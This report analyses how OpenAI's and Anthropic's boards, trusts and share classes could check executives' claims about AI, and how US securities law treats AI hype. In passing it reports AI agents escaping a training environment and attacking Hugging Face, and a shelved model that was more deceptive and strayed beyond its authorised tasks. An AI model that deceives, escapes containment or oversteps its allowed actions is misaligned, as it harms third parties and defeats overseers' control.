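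## Boards built to put a mission above profit: OpenAI and Anthropic

A government that relies on a firm's models may hesitate to challenge its executives. Directors at OpenAI and Anthropic are supposed to be able to challenge executives, because the directors owe a duty to a public mission as well as to investors. Whether they can restrain exaggerated claims depends on who appoints them, who can dismiss the chief executive, who can stop a model's release and who reviews executives' public statements.

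### Altman's dismissal and return

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, but it left the non-profit's board in charge. Investors had no vote on that board, and its directors could dismiss the chief executive whenever they chose.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman and removed Greg Brockman as chairman. They said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that employees then revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman was back within four days. Most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

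More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many of them admired him, and the board had told them almost nothing. They also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at more than $80 billion, and the sale might have collapsed without Altman. Once several hundred people had signed, the rest had more reason to join them, because anyone who sided with the board risked owning shares in a company with almost no staff.

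The directors therefore had a legal power they could not use in practice. Their silence made this worse, because employees who had seen specific evidence might still have backed Altman, but they would have had something to weigh against the share sale.

Helen Toner, one of the four directors, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, and that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. By then the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed Altman's removal for OpenAI's new board. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust and found that Altman's conduct did not require it. It also found that the old board had not acted out of concern about safety, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers.

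By this account, the best-known attempt by a frontier AI firm's board to discipline its chief executive was not about hype. It is still relevant, because a board that cannot trust what its chief executive tells it has little chance of checking his public claims. The review is limited evidence, since the new board commissioned it after Altman had returned and OpenAI published only the summary.

### OpenAI's two boards

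When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its commercial business became a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares. Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general. The foundation's own directors choose their successors.

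The company's board can dismiss Altman. If it refused to, the foundation could replace the board. But Altman is a director of both, and according to the critics' website *OpenAI Report Card*, all but two of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the foundation's safety and security committee, and Paul Christiano, who attends the company's board meetings without a vote. If those two wanted the foundation to overrule the company's board, they would have to persuade four members of that board.

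One advantage of the overlap is that directors who sit on the company's board see its forecasts and test results, while a fully separate foundation would depend on whatever the company chose to pass on. The drawback is that these directors spend much of their time on the company's growth. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

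The foundation also gains from high expectations. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, its 26% stake is worth about $220 billion, which it intends to spend on charitable work. It will receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation's directors cannot keep this money for themselves, but a director who wants to fund medical research has a legitimate reason to welcome a rising valuation.

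OpenAI's rules on releasing models are more detailed. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, a group of staff assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The foundation's safety committee can overrule him. The memorandum lets it demand changes to safety procedures and halt a release even when the model meets the company's own thresholds.

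That power is strong because the committee does not need to prove that anyone broke a rule. But it does need to understand the model, and it depends on staff for that. *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved in about two years, and outside groups have questioned whether the committee has enough resources. Other teams may have taken over the work, but the closures make it harder for outsiders to judge how well the committee can do its job.

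No published OpenAI document assigns anyone to review what executives say about AI progress. Kolter's committee could halt a model's release, but it has no comparable authority over what executives say about the model.

### The Musk trial

Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and now runs a rival, sued it in 2024 for abandoning its charitable purpose. He wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure unwound. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that after three weeks of testimony, jurors took two hours to reject his claims because he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises, so the outcome isn't evidence for or against its governance.

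The case did produce testimony about 2023 from former board members. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman. In his deposition, he described a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He testified that much of his evidence came from one colleague, Mira Murati, and that he had not checked all of it with the other people involved. He had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

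This testimony supports both sides of the argument over Altman's firing. The public did not know in 2023 that a senior insider had made a serious, detailed charge about Altman's honesty. But the directors acted on partly second-hand evidence and misjudged the people whose support they needed. A board that wanted to challenge a chief executive's account of a model would face the same difficulty, because it would probably have to rely on a few employees willing to talk.

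Documents from the case also revealed what some directors own. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum with California. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held Cerebras shares, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. *OpenAI Report Card* puts the combined value of Altman's stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, a software company that partners with OpenAI.

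*OpenAI Report Card* calls this a pattern of self-dealing. The shareholdings alone don't establish that, because OpenAI may have needed the chips, and directors without a stake may have approved the contract. But the shareholdings do give three of OpenAI's leaders a second reason to favour optimistic forecasts. If demand for AI is going to double, OpenAI needs more chips, and a company these leaders partly own sells them.

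### What the critics and OpenAI say after a year

The report card, published a year after the restructuring, said OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for control by the non-profit "but not the intent". The memorandum gave the foundation a year to add a second director who did not sit on the company's board, and the foundation appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. The critics suspect the appointment was a publicity move, because OpenAI was then facing an uproar over AI agents that had escaped a training environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the foundation had to appoint somebody by October anyway, so the timing is weak evidence of its motives. It counts in OpenAI's favour that the foundation chose a prominent safety researcher when a friendly businessman would have met the requirement.

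The critics complain that OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from the foundation's mission statement and that its safety reforms since the Hugging Face attack remain voluntary.

OpenAI says the non-profit is still in control and now has far more money for its mission. After the attack, the company asked California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits, and it disclosed several other incidents itself. In its November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk*, it said stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It has also agreed to let outside assessors work inside the company.

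The two accounts mostly cover different things. The critics are right that nine of 11 directors have divided duties, and nothing OpenAI has done since has changed that. OpenAI's actions are better evidence of how its managers behave under pressure from regulators. Neither account covers who would check a claim that the company had reached AGI.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic divides financial and voting rights among five share classes. The table draws on Anthropic's prospectus and Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

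| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
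| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, fills four of the seven seats on the board. The founders' Class F share decides the elections for the other three and almost every other shareholder vote. An investor who bought every Class A share on the market therefore could not choose any director. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding the trust's and the founders' voting powers together, because they apply to different votes.

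The trust's power grew in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an explanation on Harvard Law School's governance forum, describes an original design in which the trustees chose one of five directors, then two, then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. This introduced an untested body cautiously, but left the trust weakest while Anthropic was establishing its strategy.

The trustees elect their own successors, but Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could either protect the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

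The founders can give away nearly all their wealth without losing control. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price of $83, and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. A founder who has done so gains $48 million, instead of $240 million, when the share price rises by a dollar. This should weaken the personal motive to exaggerate but may not remove it, because the remaining shares would still be worth about $4 billion at the offering price and the charities also benefit from a higher price. Rijo found that Dario Amodei also holds the votes on shares that belong to two charities.

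Wise (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO Live* that four of the seven founders can decide how the Class F share votes. If no majority agrees, Lichtenberg explains, the share's votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Anthropic's board will then switch to staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so shareholders can never replace all the directors at once.

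Investors have done fairly well with founder-controlled companies. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while companies with a single class trailed them by 2.4 points. The figures don't prove that the extra votes helped, because founders of unusually promising companies may be better placed to demand them.

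The board, most of whose members are appointed by the trust, can dismiss Amodei as chief executive. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* describes choosing and overseeing the chief executive as the board's job. But the founders could still use their Class F share to keep him on the board, where he would help supervise his successor.

It is less clear who can stop a release. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to leave the decision on a dangerous model to the board. The trustees cannot step in directly, because the prospectus denies them authority over daily management and strategy, as Popular AI reports. Anthropic must tell them in advance about certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate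 structure* (loops, 2026) gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example.

None of the documents Anthropic has described assigns a director, committee or trustee to review executives' public claims about AI. A listed company's audit committee oversees its accounts, which don't cover what an executive says in an interview about how soon AGI will arrive.

### Overruling the trust

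Mowshowitz concluded from the full prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outsiders had suspected for years that such a power existed. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that large enough majorities of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it didn't say how large those majorities had to be.

Older versions of the company's charter offered more protection than that suggests. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, an analysis of one such version, found that changing the trust through the charter also required approval from at least 75% of the directors. On a board of seven, that would mean six directors, including at least three of the four the trust chose. It warned that a separate trust agreement, then secret, might contain an easier route. In early October 2026, loops reached a similar conclusion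 because the charter then in force gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. Anthropic filed the trust agreement as an exhibit to its prospectus that month, according to Rijo.

Employees now have a formal say through Class E. On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic says only that they vote on "certain limited matters", which gives investors little help in working out when the trustees' decisions are final. OpenAI's experience suggests that the size of the required majority, normally the most important detail, may matter less than it seems. More than 90% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter supporting Altman, enough to pass almost any threshold a company could reasonably set.

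Employees at Anthropic also own ordinary shares, so they would be most tempted to overrule the trust when its caution was about to cost them money. Giving them a formal vote is still better than what happened at OpenAI, because staff who object to the trustees can say so without threatening to destroy the company. Rijo reports that they also lose their Class E shares if they join a rival, which makes a threat of mass departure, like the one OpenAI's employees made, less effective.

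The override may be justified, since trustees can make mistakes and nobody outside the trust elects them. But it means the trust restrains the founders only as long as the founders and their staff do not unite against it.

### What the prospectus says about danger

Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic's prospectus warns investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Few companies have put such a warning in a prospectus, and it is hard to accuse Anthropic of hiding these risks.

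Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus plays down the danger by saying little about existential risk, and saying it in the passive voice, which presents a catastrophe as something that might happen rather than something Anthropic might do. The prospectus treats most failures to make AI follow human intentions as ordinary engineering problems. He also thinks it plays down how much money Anthropic would give up for safety. The prospectus stresses "closing the loop", in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Many safety researchers consider closing that loop one of the most dangerous steps a company could take.

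Amodei has been blunter in public. At an Axios event in September 2025, he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI at 25%. If he still thought so a year later, a brief warning in a very long document gives investors a much milder impression than he would give them in person. But he may have changed his mind, and "really badly" covers many outcomes short of extinction. Companies also write risk factors with lawyers, who prefer listing what could go wrong to estimating how likely it is.

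Anthropic states the governance risks much more plainly. It tells buyers of Class A shares that they generally cannot affect any shareholder vote or election of directors "regardless of how they vote".

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, Anthropic lists among its main advantages a "low-ego, truth-seeking environment" in which the capability and safety of AI are "mutually reinforcing". The "low-ego" claim is puffery. Safety and capability do sometimes reinforce each other, since businesses will pay more for a model that does what they ask, but a safety problem can also keep a capable model off the market, as OpenAI found in September.

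### An AGI announcement that two directors doubt

A hypothetical case shows how these powers would work against an overclaim. A company's new model beats skilled workers on 70% of the tasks in a test that covers 40 office jobs. The company's staff designed the test, and no task takes longer than a day. In two weeks, employees and early investors will be able to sell shares. The chief executive wants to say on stage before then, "We have achieved AGI." Two directors think the results support only the narrower claim that the model does most short office tasks better than skilled workers.

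| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve the announcement? | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who could order the chief executive to wait? | A majority of the company's board | A majority of the company's board |
| If that board refuses, who can change it? | The foundation, by a vote of its 11 directors | The trust, but only for four of the seven seats |
| Who could hold back the model? | The chief executive or the foundation's safety committee | The board, though no explicit rule sends the decision there |
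| Who could overrule the doubters? | Other directors, or staff who threaten to leave | Other directors, or founders and employees who vote together |

At either firm, the two directors may hear about the announcement when everyone else does. If they find out in time, they can ask for the test results and a board meeting.

OpenAI's directors would probably think of the safety committee, which can halt the release even if it can't stop the speech. But that power fits the problem badly, because the directors think the model is less capable than the chief executive says, and a less capable model is usually less dangerous. They would do better to take the claim at face value. If the company has a system that outperforms people at most valuable work, the committee should want far more safety testing than an office assistant needs. If that testing would delay the October launch, the chief executive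 might well stop calling the model "AGI".

The rules on conflicts of interest help less. When OpenAI restructured, Delaware's attorney general secured a requirement that the company's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. The chief executive would argue that this requirement doesn't cover a speech because a speech is marketing.

At Anthropic, the two doubters need two more votes, and four votes are enough if the trust chose all four directors. An empty seat would make this harder. Jay Kreps, a director chosen by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and loops found that the trust had still not replaced him in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other shareholders. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. The directors would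 then be arguing about whether an announcement shortly before a share sale creates such a conflict. A vacancy that looks like an administrative delay can therefore decide whether the trust's directors have a majority.

The trustees could back the doubters by replacing any of their own four directors who sided with the chief executive, but that takes time and the announcement is days away. Dismissing the chief executive would be quicker but out of proportion to a single exaggerated sentence, and both boards know what happened when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023. The doubters' most realistic option is to threaten embarrassment by telling the chief executive that they will record their dissent in the minutes, which a court might later read. They would have much more influence if the claim were going into a prospectus, because directors can be personally liable for its contents.

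A modest rule would help the doubters at both firms. Before claiming that a model has reached AGI or can replace a profession, the company could give a named director two days' notice, along with the evidence and the definition used. If two directors objected, the company could still make the claim but would have to publish the test results with it. The chief executive in the example could still say "AGI" on stage, and listeners could look up the 40 jobs and the one-day limit. The rule would take little effort to follow, but it would not cover unguarded answers in interviews, where executives have made several of their boldest claims.

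### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

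This is good evidence that OpenAI's managers will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but weaker evidence about the board. Jain works for the company, and under the Preparedness Framework the decision belonged to Altman or someone he had designated. If the procedure worked as written, the foundation's committee never needed to use its power to halt a release. That power may have made managers more careful, but outsiders cannot tell whether they acted out of fear of the committee or would have been cautious anyway.

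OpenAI also had other reasons to wait. California's attorney general was already investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and another incident would have badly hurt the company. GPT-6 Astra, which Mowshowitz called impressive, was less than four weeks old, so customers already had a strong new model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after a short delay.

Earlier that month, Brockman had introduced GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Within four weeks, OpenAI held back a model that failed its tests but let its president make a claim that its tests could not support. Only the model had to pass through a formal procedure with written standards. Still, Jain deserves some credit for telling the public that OpenAI's newest model had got worse in an important respect, since an executive with shares has reason to keep such news quiet.

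OpenAI's slowness to go public is harder to interpret as restraint. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the company was considering filing to go public as early as the second half of 2026. It had not published a prospectus by early December 2026, and may not list until 2027. The decision to list belongs to the company's board, which includes Altman, not to its safety staff or the foundation's committee.

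The directors may have wanted to fix the company's safety problems before inviting the public to invest. They also had ordinary reasons to wait. Musk's lawsuit threatened the company until May, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, to scrutinise Altman's business dealings before any listing. OpenAI could wait because private investors had just given it $122 billion.

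Waiting to go public has mixed effects on hype. It removes, for now, the temptation to talk up a share sale, but it also postpones the disclosures a prospectus would require.

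## Securities and consumer law as a check on claims

US securities law sets much stricter rules for what a company writes in a prospectus than for what its chief executive says in an interview. It allows optimism in both places, but investors can sue over false or misleading statements, and what they have to prove depends on where the statement appeared.

### What an investor has to prove

Rule 10b-5 is the main US rule against securities fraud. It covers anything a person says in connection with the purchase or sale of a security, whether in an annual report or on a podcast. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices* sets out its text, which bans untrue statements of material fact and also true statements that mislead because they leave something out. Courts have added further requirements, so an investor who sues normally has to prove four things:

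1. The statement was false or misleading about something material, meaning something that would matter to a reasonable investor.
2. The speaker knew this or was reckless about it.
3. The investor relied on the statement. For widely traded shares, courts usually presume this, because a public falsehood distorts the price that everyone pays.
4. The falsehood caused the investor's loss. The Supreme Court has required this link since 2005, as Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) points out, so a fall in the share price is not enough by itself.

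The second requirement protects sincere enthusiasts. An executive who believes that a coding agent can do an engineer's whole job may be overclaiming, but the claim is not fraud unless the belief was reckless, for example because the executive refused to look at the test results. It is also hard for outsiders to prove what an executive knew. Since 1995, investors have had to set out facts that strongly suggest knowledge before they can demand the company's internal documents.

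Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is much tougher. It applies to the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. According to the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, anyone who bought the shares can sue if the filing misstated a material fact or left out a required one. The buyer does not have to show intent to deceive or, at first, reliance. The law firm Bracewell (2023) calls this "perhaps the easiest" claim for a plaintiff to bring.

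The company is liable even for an honest mistake in its prospectus. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the document was accurate. Directors therefore have a personal reason to ask for the evidence behind a prospectus, even if they would never question what the chief executive says in an interview.

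Investors can lose more to hype than they can recover under Section 11, which excludes any amount paid above the offering price. Suppose a company sells shares at $100, an investor pays $130 on the first day of trading, and the price is $60 when the investor sues. The investor can recover at most $40 a share, or $25 if the company proves that $15 of the fall had nothing to do with the false statement.

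Investors must also trace their shares to the faulty filing. In March 2026, a federal appeals court threw out a claim against Barclays because the investors could not trace theirs. Tracing gets harder once employees and early backers start selling shares that were never part of the offering. Investors also lose the right to sue no later than three years after the offering, which is a short time for testing promises about AGI. An investor who finds in 2030 that SpaceX's June 2026 prospectus misdescribed its technology will be too late to bring a Section 11 claim.

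### Puffery and the safe harbour for forecasts

Courts dismiss claims based on puffery because they assume that no reasonable investor relies on vague praise when buying shares. Forecasts have had separate protection since 1995, when Congress created a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements so that companies could publish forecasts without facing a lawsuit whenever one proved wrong.

Under the U.S. Code, a listed company is protected from private lawsuits over a forecast if it labels the statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. It is also protected if the investor cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false; proving recklessness is not enough. Because either condition is sufficient, the law, read literally, lets a company publish a forecast it does not believe if it includes meaningful warnings. Some courts avoid that result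 by ruling that a warning is not meaningful if it hides a problem the company already knows about.

The safe harbour law does not require companies to update their forecasts. If a chief executive predicts a breakthrough in January and learns in March that the research has failed, this law does not require them to say so. The law protects companies and executives only from private lawsuits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can still bring its own case.

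Congress excluded initial public offerings, when a company first sells shares to the public, from this protection. SpaceX and Anthropic therefore had the least protection when they had the most to gain from enthusiasm. Amanda Rose, a law professor, told the SEC that the exclusion prevents nearly all public disclosure of managers' projections in these offerings and leaves investors worse off. She has a point, since investors most need forecasts from companies with little history. But the exclusion also discourages companies from using wild forecasts to sell their shares.

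The statutory safe harbour does not cover private firms such as OpenAI either. However, both public and private companies can use the older, judge-made "bespeaks caution" doctrine (Venable, *Forward-Looking Statements*, 2024), under which a forecast with enough warnings does not mislead.

### Four statements

The table shows how these rules would probably apply to four statements about AI.

| Statement | Type | Chief executive of a listed company, in an interview | Prospectus for a first share sale |
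|---|---|---|---|
| "We will transform the world." | Puffery | Safe | Safe |
| "We expect AGI by 2028." | Forecast and opinion | Safe unless an investor proves that the speaker knew it was false | Risky if the company does not believe it or hides evidence against it |
| "Our model completes 46% of these tasks." | Present fact | Risky if the speaker knows it is wrong or misleading, or is reckless | Risky even if the mistake is honest |
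| "Our product is fully automated," when people do the work | False present fact | Fraud if the speaker knows and investors care | The company is liable if investors care |

The AGI forecast is the hardest to classify. It might count as puffery if the speaker never defines AGI. If it has a definite meaning and appears in a prospectus, it falls under *Omnicare*, a 2015 Supreme Court ruling on statements of opinion. Under that ruling, a sincere opinion that turns out to be wrong is not an untrue statement of fact, but it can still mislead if the speaker omits facts about its basis that an investor would expect to hear. If a company's own researchers put AGI in the mid-2030s and the prospectus said only "we expect AGI by 2028", the company would face a serious risk of liability.

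The 46% in the third statement is OpenAI's estimate for its own research agents in October 2026. A figure like this can be accurate but misleading. If a company had dropped the hardest tasks after seeing the results, or if its model had often deleted files while completing the rest, investors could argue that the company had told them a half-truth.

These rules create an awkward incentive to favor empty claims over useful ones. Of the four statements, the test result is the most useful but carries a real legal risk, so a lawyer editing a speech only to avoid lawsuits would cut it. The lawyer would keep the line about transforming the world, which is the emptiest and carries no legal risk.

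### Regulators' cases against AI washing

US authorities have mostly pursued plainly false claims about what a product was doing at the time. The cases in this table come from *The First Real Test*, a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, except for Presto's, which comes from a January 2025 SEC order.

| Company and year of charges | What it claimed | What the authorities said was true | Outcome |
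|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, 2024 | Its AI could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big" | It lacked the AI abilities it advertised | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false or misleading | $175,000 penalty |
| Kubient, 2024 | Its AI caught far more advertising fraud than competing products | It had analysed no actual data | Its former chief executive pleaded guilty in a related accounting-fraud case and got a year and a day in prison |
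| Presto, 2025 | Its AI took drive-through orders without human help | People had to step in on the vast majority of orders | An order to stop, with no fine, partly because of its poor finances |
| Nate, 2025 | Its app bought goods online "without human intervention" | Contractors placed the orders by hand | Its founder, Albert Saniger, has pleaded not guilty |

The Nate case best shows how investors can be fooled. Saniger raised more than $40 million and claimed a success rate of 93% to 97%. Prosecutors say that the actual automation rate was "effectively zero" and that workers in a Philippine call center, and later also in Romania, entered customers' purchases by hand. He allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that tracked automation and had staff handle investors' orders first. An investor who tested the app would have seen the goods arrive, but not whether software or a person had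 placed the order.

Saniger's case may be the first of these to reach trial. Delphia and Global Predictions settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court examined the SEC's reasoning. A judge had scheduled a status conference in Saniger's criminal case for 5 November 2026.

Quinn Emanuel sees nothing legally new in this. The SEC accused Theranos of much the same thing in 2018, and in 2021 the truck maker Nikola paid $125 million to settle charges that partly concerned a promotional video in which a prototype appeared to drive but was rolling downhill. Nikola's founder, Trevor Milton, also faced criminal charges but received a presidential pardon in March 2025. The pardon weakens the deterrent for other founders, though the case of Kubient's founder shows that prison is still possible.

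None of the five cases concerned a forecast about AGI. They are also a poor guide to frontier AI firms, because those firms' main products work. The nearest equivalent at a frontier firm would be a claim that a model had solved a problem alone when it had undisclosed help from staff.

### Rulings on investors' lawsuits

Private investors have brought more varied claims. Opendoor, which buys and sells homes, told investors that its pricing algorithm could adjust quickly to a changing market. Shareholders alleged that it could not, and that Opendoor relied on people instead. Upstart, an online lender, said its AI had a "significant advantage" over the standard FICO credit score and could "respond very dynamically to macroeconomic changes". Shareholders alleged that neither was true. Judges let both shareholder claims proceed, according to *The Rising Tide of AI-Washing Cases in Securities Fraud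 Litigation* (Christie and Manningham, 2026). Christie and Manningham's law firm represents investors.

Upstart's claim that its model had a "significant advantage" over a named rival can be tested, even though the phrase sounds like puffery. A frontier AI firm takes a similar risk when it says its model is "better than a junior lawyer."

A third ruling came in a suit by General Motors shareholders, who challenged statements that the self-driving cars of the company's Cruise subsidiary were "safer than human drivers" and truly "driverless". Shah, Riper and Nasta report in *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* that the court dismissed some of the claims as puffery but let shareholders pursue the allegation that Cruise had misrepresented how much human oversight its cars needed.

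In all three cases the judges were deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law. Most AI lawsuits have done less well. Shah and colleagues cite an analysis of nine early rulings, from 2023 to mid-2025, in which courts dismissed at least part of every case, although the investors could often revise their complaint.

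### How many lawsuits there are

The two best-known counts of AI-related class actions, in which one investor sues on behalf of many, give quite different totals. One comes from the consultancy Cornerstone Research and Stanford Law School, and the other from *AI-related securities litigation* (2026) by CRA, a rival consultancy.

| Year | Cornerstone and Stanford | CRA |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8 | 14 |
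| 2022 | 6 | 13 |
| 2023 | 7 | 9 |
| 2024 | 15 | 23 |
| 2025 | 16 | 21 |
| 2026 | 15 (January to June) | 7 (January to March) |

CRA counted 87 lawsuits in total. For the five full years, it found 80 and Cornerstone found 52. CRA searched court records for terms such as "machine learning", then read the complaints and kept any that fitted one of eight broad categories. One category covers companies that hid their use of AI, which is the reverse of AI washing. The only case in that category is against the health company CVS, whose shareholders say it secretly used algorithms to deny care to elderly patients.

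Whether a lawsuit is "about AI" is often a matter of judgement. CRA counts the lawsuit against Sema4, a diagnostics company that said its mission was to use AI to personalise medicine. Shah and colleagues started from Stanford's list but removed Sema4 and six other companies because they found no allegations specific to AI. Their final list has 51 lawsuits from 2020 to 2025.

The counts also differ on what investors complain about. Shah and colleagues found AI washing in 65% of their cases, while CRA found it in 37 of 87 (43%). Complaints about demand for AI products or the money they would make appeared in 67 of CRA's cases. The gap is partly because Shah and colleagues had no separate category for demand.

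Those complaints about demand are closer to the business of frontier AI firms. Shareholders of Fermi, which builds power and computing sites for AI, say its registration statement overstated demand and hid its dependence on one customer. Oracle, one of OpenAI's largest suppliers, faces a claim that it understated the cost of building AI infrastructure. OpenAI has never been listed, and Anthropic listed its shares only after the period these counts cover, so the totals provide little evidence about either firm's honesty.

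### What a lawsuit does and does not prove

A complaint only has to allege wrongdoing, and law firms watch for sharp falls in share prices that might support one. In the first half of 2026, AI lawsuits made up 13% of the main group of filings but 73% of the associated losses in market value, or $385 billion. Cornerstone Research warns that these losses include the effect of any news released at the same time, even if unrelated to the lawsuit, and do not indicate liability.

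Settlements are weak evidence too, because a company may pay to avoid the cost of a trial. Shah and colleagues found eight settled AI cases, with a median payment of about $4 million, compared with nearly $13 million for securities class actions in general. The payments ranged from $1.3 million to $189 million, so the median could easily change as more cases settle.

Securities class actions rarely reach a jury verdict. Three did in the first half of 2026, none of them about AI, and the defendants won two. Elon Musk lost the third, in which a jury found that he had made false or misleading statements about the number of fake accounts on Twitter. Musk was buying Twitter, so the case was about disparaging a company rather than hyping it.

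Critics who trade shares are subject to the same law. In June 2026 a jury convicted Andrew Left, a well-known short seller, of securities fraud. According to the US Department of Justice, he published dramatic opinions about companies and then traded contrary to the position he had presented to the public. Short sellers can still be a useful source of bad news for a board, as Jensen advised, but their claims need as much checking as an executive's.

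The absence of a lawsuit does not prove that a company's claims were honest. Investors can recover money only if they have lost some, so an overclaim usually goes unpunished while the share price keeps rising. Courts will therefore test few of the claims that helped create a boom while it lasts.

### Private firms and people who never bought a share

Rule 10b-5 applies to the sale of any security, including shares in a private company, which is how prosecutors could charge Nate's founder. But a private firm does not have to publish quarterly accounts or a prospectus, so outsiders have much less to check its claims against. Its investors also have no Section 11 claim without a registered offering, and each generally has to prove reliance individually because there is no public market price that a falsehood could distort.

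An investor who bought Anthropic's shares soon after Dario Amodei's October 2025 claim about AI writing 90% of the company's code would find it hard to sue over it. The investor would have to prove that the claim was misleading even though Amodei had qualified it, that he knew this or was reckless, and that the investor had relied on an interview rather than on the company's private data. The investor has also almost certainly made money since, so there would be no loss to recover.

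When Anthropic put a similar figure in its prospectus a year later, it became liable for any error in the number, even an honest one. OpenAI can still describe its progress without that risk.

Securities law also offers no remedy to people who rely on a claim without buying or selling shares. Ursula von der Leyen's officials, who took their AGI forecast from three chief executives, could not sue under Rule 10b-5 if it proved wrong, and neither could a student who chose a degree because of what one of those executives said about jobs.

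### SpaceX's ban on class actions

A listing does not guarantee that investors can use their rights. SpaceX's bylaws ban class actions in any court or tribunal, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026). Most disputes must go to the Texas Business Court. Only federal courts can hear claims under the law behind Rule 10b-5, so the Texas court must reject them, and the bylaws then send them to private arbitration. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* argues that SpaceX's lawyers intended this result. Claims about the prospectus stay in the Texas court.

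Suppose a false statement costs 100,000 small shareholders $2,000 each. Together they have lost $200 million and could easily find a lawyer, but under the ban each would have to sue alone and spend far more than $2,000 to prove what an executive knew. In a letter reported by Fortune, pension-fund officials said the bylaws remove "the lawsuit structure essential to remedying widespread harms".

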